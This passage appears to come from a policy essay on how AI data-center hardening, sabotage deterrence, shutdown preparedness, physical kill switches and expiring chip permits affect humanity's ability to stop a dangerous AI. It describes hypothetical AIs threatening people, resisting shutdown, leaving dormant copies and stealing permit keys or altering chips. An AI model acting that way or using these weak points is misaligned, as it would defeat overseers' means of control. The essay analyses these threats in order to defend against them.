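On-site generation is the most likely of these to spread for ordinary reasons, as Crusoe's loads beside a Texas wind project suggest. The American Security Project's *Securing U.S. AI Infrastructure* (2026) recommends treating AI data centers as critical infrastructure, building more of them for redundancy, and adding new power generation faster. These measures are sensible protection for the economy against outages and attacks, but they would also protect an AI from people who wanted to stop it.

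The independence that on-site power provides depends on its fuel. A data center with its own gas turbines can run without the grid, but it still needs the gas pipeline, which Una expected to hold pressure for only one to three days without workers. Solar panels need no fuel deliveries. If they averaged a quarter of their maximum output, a site like Colossus 2 would need nearly 3,800 megawatts of panels to power its 946 megawatts of computing, plus enough batteries to last through the night.

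Spreading AI facilities across many sites protects them better from foreign missiles than from their own government's orders. RAND's Michael Mazarr argues in *Promoting Stability on the Path to Superintelligence* that neither the United States nor China could hit hundreds of AI sites in the other's homeland without using nuclear weapons. But a government with the right laws could order its own utilities to disconnect hundreds of sites. This would take longer than disconnecting one and give an AI more chances to interfere.

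Moving large data centers to remote places may help people. Hendrycks and colleagues favor it because attacking a remote site would endanger fewer civilians, which makes the threat to attack more credible. A remote site may also have only one road and one power line.

Burying data centers would protect them from bombs. Hendrycks and Khoja (2025), in *AI Deterrence Is Our Best Option*, think the largest ones would be hard to bury because of their size and the heat they produce. A buried site would still need electricity, technicians and new chips.

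Robotic maintenance would matter more, because it could remove the need for people on site. Cotra and Lee disagree about how soon robots will be reliable enough. Until then, a site can last only as long as the supply that runs out first. For example, if its solar panels last 30 years and its chips seven, but its robots break down after a year without human-made parts, repairs would stop after about a year.

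Orbital data centers are the least developed option. Sunlight above the atmosphere carries about 1.36 kilowatts per square meter, so panels that are 25 percent efficient would need to cover about 2.8 square kilometers to match the power of Colossus 2. The satellites would also need large radiators, since no air or water would carry heat away. No utility could disconnect them, and shooting them down could create debris that endangered other satellites. But their operators could shut them down by radio as long as they controlled the link. People could also stop sending replacements, and without robots or visiting crews to maintain them, the satellites would slowly wear out.

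Some hardening protects an AI from theft but still lets its owner turn off the power. RAND's *Highly Secure Inference Data Centers* (2026) proposes facilities that guard AI models against theft and tampering by foreign governments, partly with hardware that lets data travel in only one direction. RAND says operators could build them now with proven technology. Such facilities could make it harder for an AI's weights to leave the building.

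### Should AI projects stay vulnerable?

The most developed proposal for keeping AI facilities vulnerable is Mutual Assured AI Malfunction, in which states threaten each other's AI projects and sabotage any rival's bid for AI dominance. For example, if a government set thousands of AIs to improving AI without human help, its rivals might begin with covert interference, then move to open cyberattacks and finally physical strikes.

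Hendrycks and Khoja stress that their proposal depends on preemption, whereas nuclear deterrence depends on retaliation after an attack. A state only has to be able to damage its rival's project before the project succeeds. They argue that states can already do this, since the data centers are large and the chip supply chain is fragile. Hardening a project would take time and money away from the race and warn rivals that its owner had hostile intentions. Hendrycks and colleagues compare restraint in hardening to the Anti-Ballistic Missile Treaty's limits on missile defense.

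*AI Governance to Avoid Extinction* (2025) points out that states could make this kind of deterrence more stable by giving each other a better view of their projects, or by reducing their own computing so that a sudden bid for dominance would take longer.

Mazarr thinks the proposal reverses the logic of nuclear deterrence. He argues that the Cold War didn't become open war because neither side could strike first without suffering retaliation, while this plan relies on a standing threat to strike first. He expects it to produce a "hair-trigger balance of AI terror," with each government anxiously watching the other for signs of a breakthrough. He would rather have both countries promise not to attack each other's AI projects, and disperse, conceal and harden their own. Frelinger and Mueller (2026), in *The AGI Rideout Strategy for Reducing Strategic Risk and Promoting Stability*, also recommend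 making AI infrastructure more resilient.

Peter Wildeford and Delaney add in *Mutual sabotage of AI probably won't work* that AI progress has no clear equivalent of a missile launch. A country could approach superintelligence in many small steps, none alarming enough to justify an attack. They describe hardening and secrecy as a possible but risky American strategy. In a comment on the article, a defender of the proposal replied that states should try to stay vulnerable to each other even as the technology changes, for example by agreeing to keep their computing centralized.

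Mazarr's advice is more convincing if the main danger is a rival government, because a country that knows its data centers will survive has less reason to panic. But if the danger is the AI inside those data centers, the same defenses could protect it from the people who built them. A government could partly avoid this conflict by building data centers that can withstand a foreign attack but still have switches their own operators can reach. Concealing the sites is harder to reconcile with human control, since local officials and utilities can't help shut down a site they don't know about.

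Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum (2025), in *Against racing to AGI*, expect deterrence by sabotage to be temporary. Algorithms and chips would keep improving, so developers would eventually be able to make dangerous systems without giant data centers. Better security could end this deterrence even sooner. If cyberattacks and covert sabotage stopped working, states could threaten only missile strikes, and a mistaken belief about what was inside a data center could start a nuclear war. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum still think deterrence by sabotage deserves study, because an unrestrained AI race could also lead to nuclear war.

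Hendrycks and Khoja accept that the arrangement is temporary, and want it to hold for some years, until states can agree on limits they can verify. Whether it would work even that long depends on how much damage sabotage can do. MIRI's *Refining MAIM* (2025) argues that sabotage would delay AI projects without stopping them. Stuxnet, the computer worm that damaged Iranian nuclear equipment, probably affected only 11 percent of the centrifuges it could have. In exercises with players representing the United States and China, sabotage often slowed both countries' AI projects, but the essay's author had never seen it stop them. These were only games, but they suggest that the threat of sabotage is a weaker deterrent than it first appears. MIRI would draw the line earlier, at advanced chipmaking or the concentration of chips in data centers, because both are easier to monitor.

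### Making an attack or a shutdown less harmful

People can weaken an AI's threat by reducing the harm it could do. In the earlier ultimatum example, people would lose 40 units by giving in and 100 if the AI attacked. If vaccines, protective equipment and stored food reduced the loss from an attack to 35, people would do better to refuse even if they were certain the AI would attack. Jackson, writing for RAND in July 2026, argued that the ability to withstand AI-caused disruption matters more as it becomes more severe and spreads more easily between systems.

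This protection is expensive, and people may never need it. It could also fail if they prepare for the wrong attack. A country with excellent defenses against disease may still have a fragile power grid, and an AI would presumably threaten whatever people had neglected.

Preparing for a shutdown is different because the harm from a shutdown is self-inflicted. Gruetzemacher (2026), in *AI Loss of Control Incident Management*, argues that officials are more likely to order an emergency shutdown if they know people can cope with it. An AI planning a takeover would then be less certain of succeeding. He prioritizes food, medicines and backup power.

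In the earlier example, a global shutdown that did 50 units of harm was never worthwhile, because giving in did only 40. If preparations reduced the shutdown's harm to 15, it would be worthwhile as long as it left less than a 25 percent chance of an attack. Hospitals that can work from paper records and shops that can take cash would therefore make the threat to cut off an AI more believable.

These preparations mean paying for systems and skills that people rarely use. They fail if the backup depends, without anyone noticing, on something people plan to shut down, as when a hospital keeps its emergency contact list in the cloud. Gruetzemacher warns that restoring power before the threat is gone could bring back an AI that had left dormant copies behind. People would therefore need enough supplies to last through the search for those copies as well as the shutdown.

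If a shutdown would do people little harm, they might order one more readily, which could also threaten an AI that is behaving well. The approval rules described above would help here.

### Keeping an AI dependent on purpose

People could design data centers to depend on human workers. A site might need a person to replace certain parts or restart the cooling after a fault, with no connection that lets software do it. If those workers died, the AI would lose computing without anyone having to shut it down. While alive, the workers would also have regular opportunities to notice anything suspicious. But these sites would be slower to repair and more expensive to run, so a company that used robots instead would have an advantage.

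The arrangement fails if the AI needs too few people. Ten technicians, under threat, could keep a site running while everyone else died. A. Nobody, a pseudonymous essayist, imagines an AI that keeps a small human population to repair its machines after a disaster such as a severe solar storm, though the essayist doubts it would need them. Such dependence would save only a few caretakers. It would protect humanity in general only if the work required many people in many places, along with the society that feeds and trains them, and if robots couldn't soon learn to do it.

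Energy regulation offers more direct control. Governments could refuse to connect a large data center to the grid until its owner shows that officials can shut down both the grid supply and the backup generators. They could also limit how much fuel the center stores. Gruetzemacher recommends physical switches under human control for energy infrastructure, because software cannot operate a switch that it has no physical means of reaching, however intelligent it is.

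Limits on backup power would make data centers less reliable for hospitals and banks, so those users might need separate facilities. The rules could also drive AI companies to build in other countries or leave the grid. Some policies already push in that direction, such as Ireland's requirement that new data centers provide their own generating capacity, which helps its grid but could make the sites harder to cut off. The rules would have to cover private power plants as well as grid connections, or they would miss the sites that are hardest to control.

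Chips could also stop working unless people regularly renewed their digital permits. Hendrycks and colleagues suggest this as part of their plan to keep advanced chips away from dangerous groups. People could then stop the chips by doing nothing. With 30-day permits that expired on different days, a third of the chips would stop within ten days of the last renewal and all of them within a month. Control of chips would become a fairly fast source of leverage instead of a very slow one, and it would still work if an attack killed the people who issued the permits.

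Shorter permits would stop an AI sooner but make accidents worse. If the permit office were out of action for a day, every chip with a one-day permit would stop, compared with about 3 percent of those with 30-day permits. Whoever controlled the office would also have enormous power over the economy. Governments could share that power by requiring three of five offices in different countries to approve each renewal. An AI would then have to coerce at least three offices to get a permit renewed.

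The system would fail if an AI stole the keys used to sign permits, found a flaw in the signature method or altered the chips to skip the check. It also wouldn't cover chips already sold without it, so it would take years to reach most of the world's computing. Even if the system worked perfectly, an AI whose permits were about to expire would know exactly how long it had left to attack.
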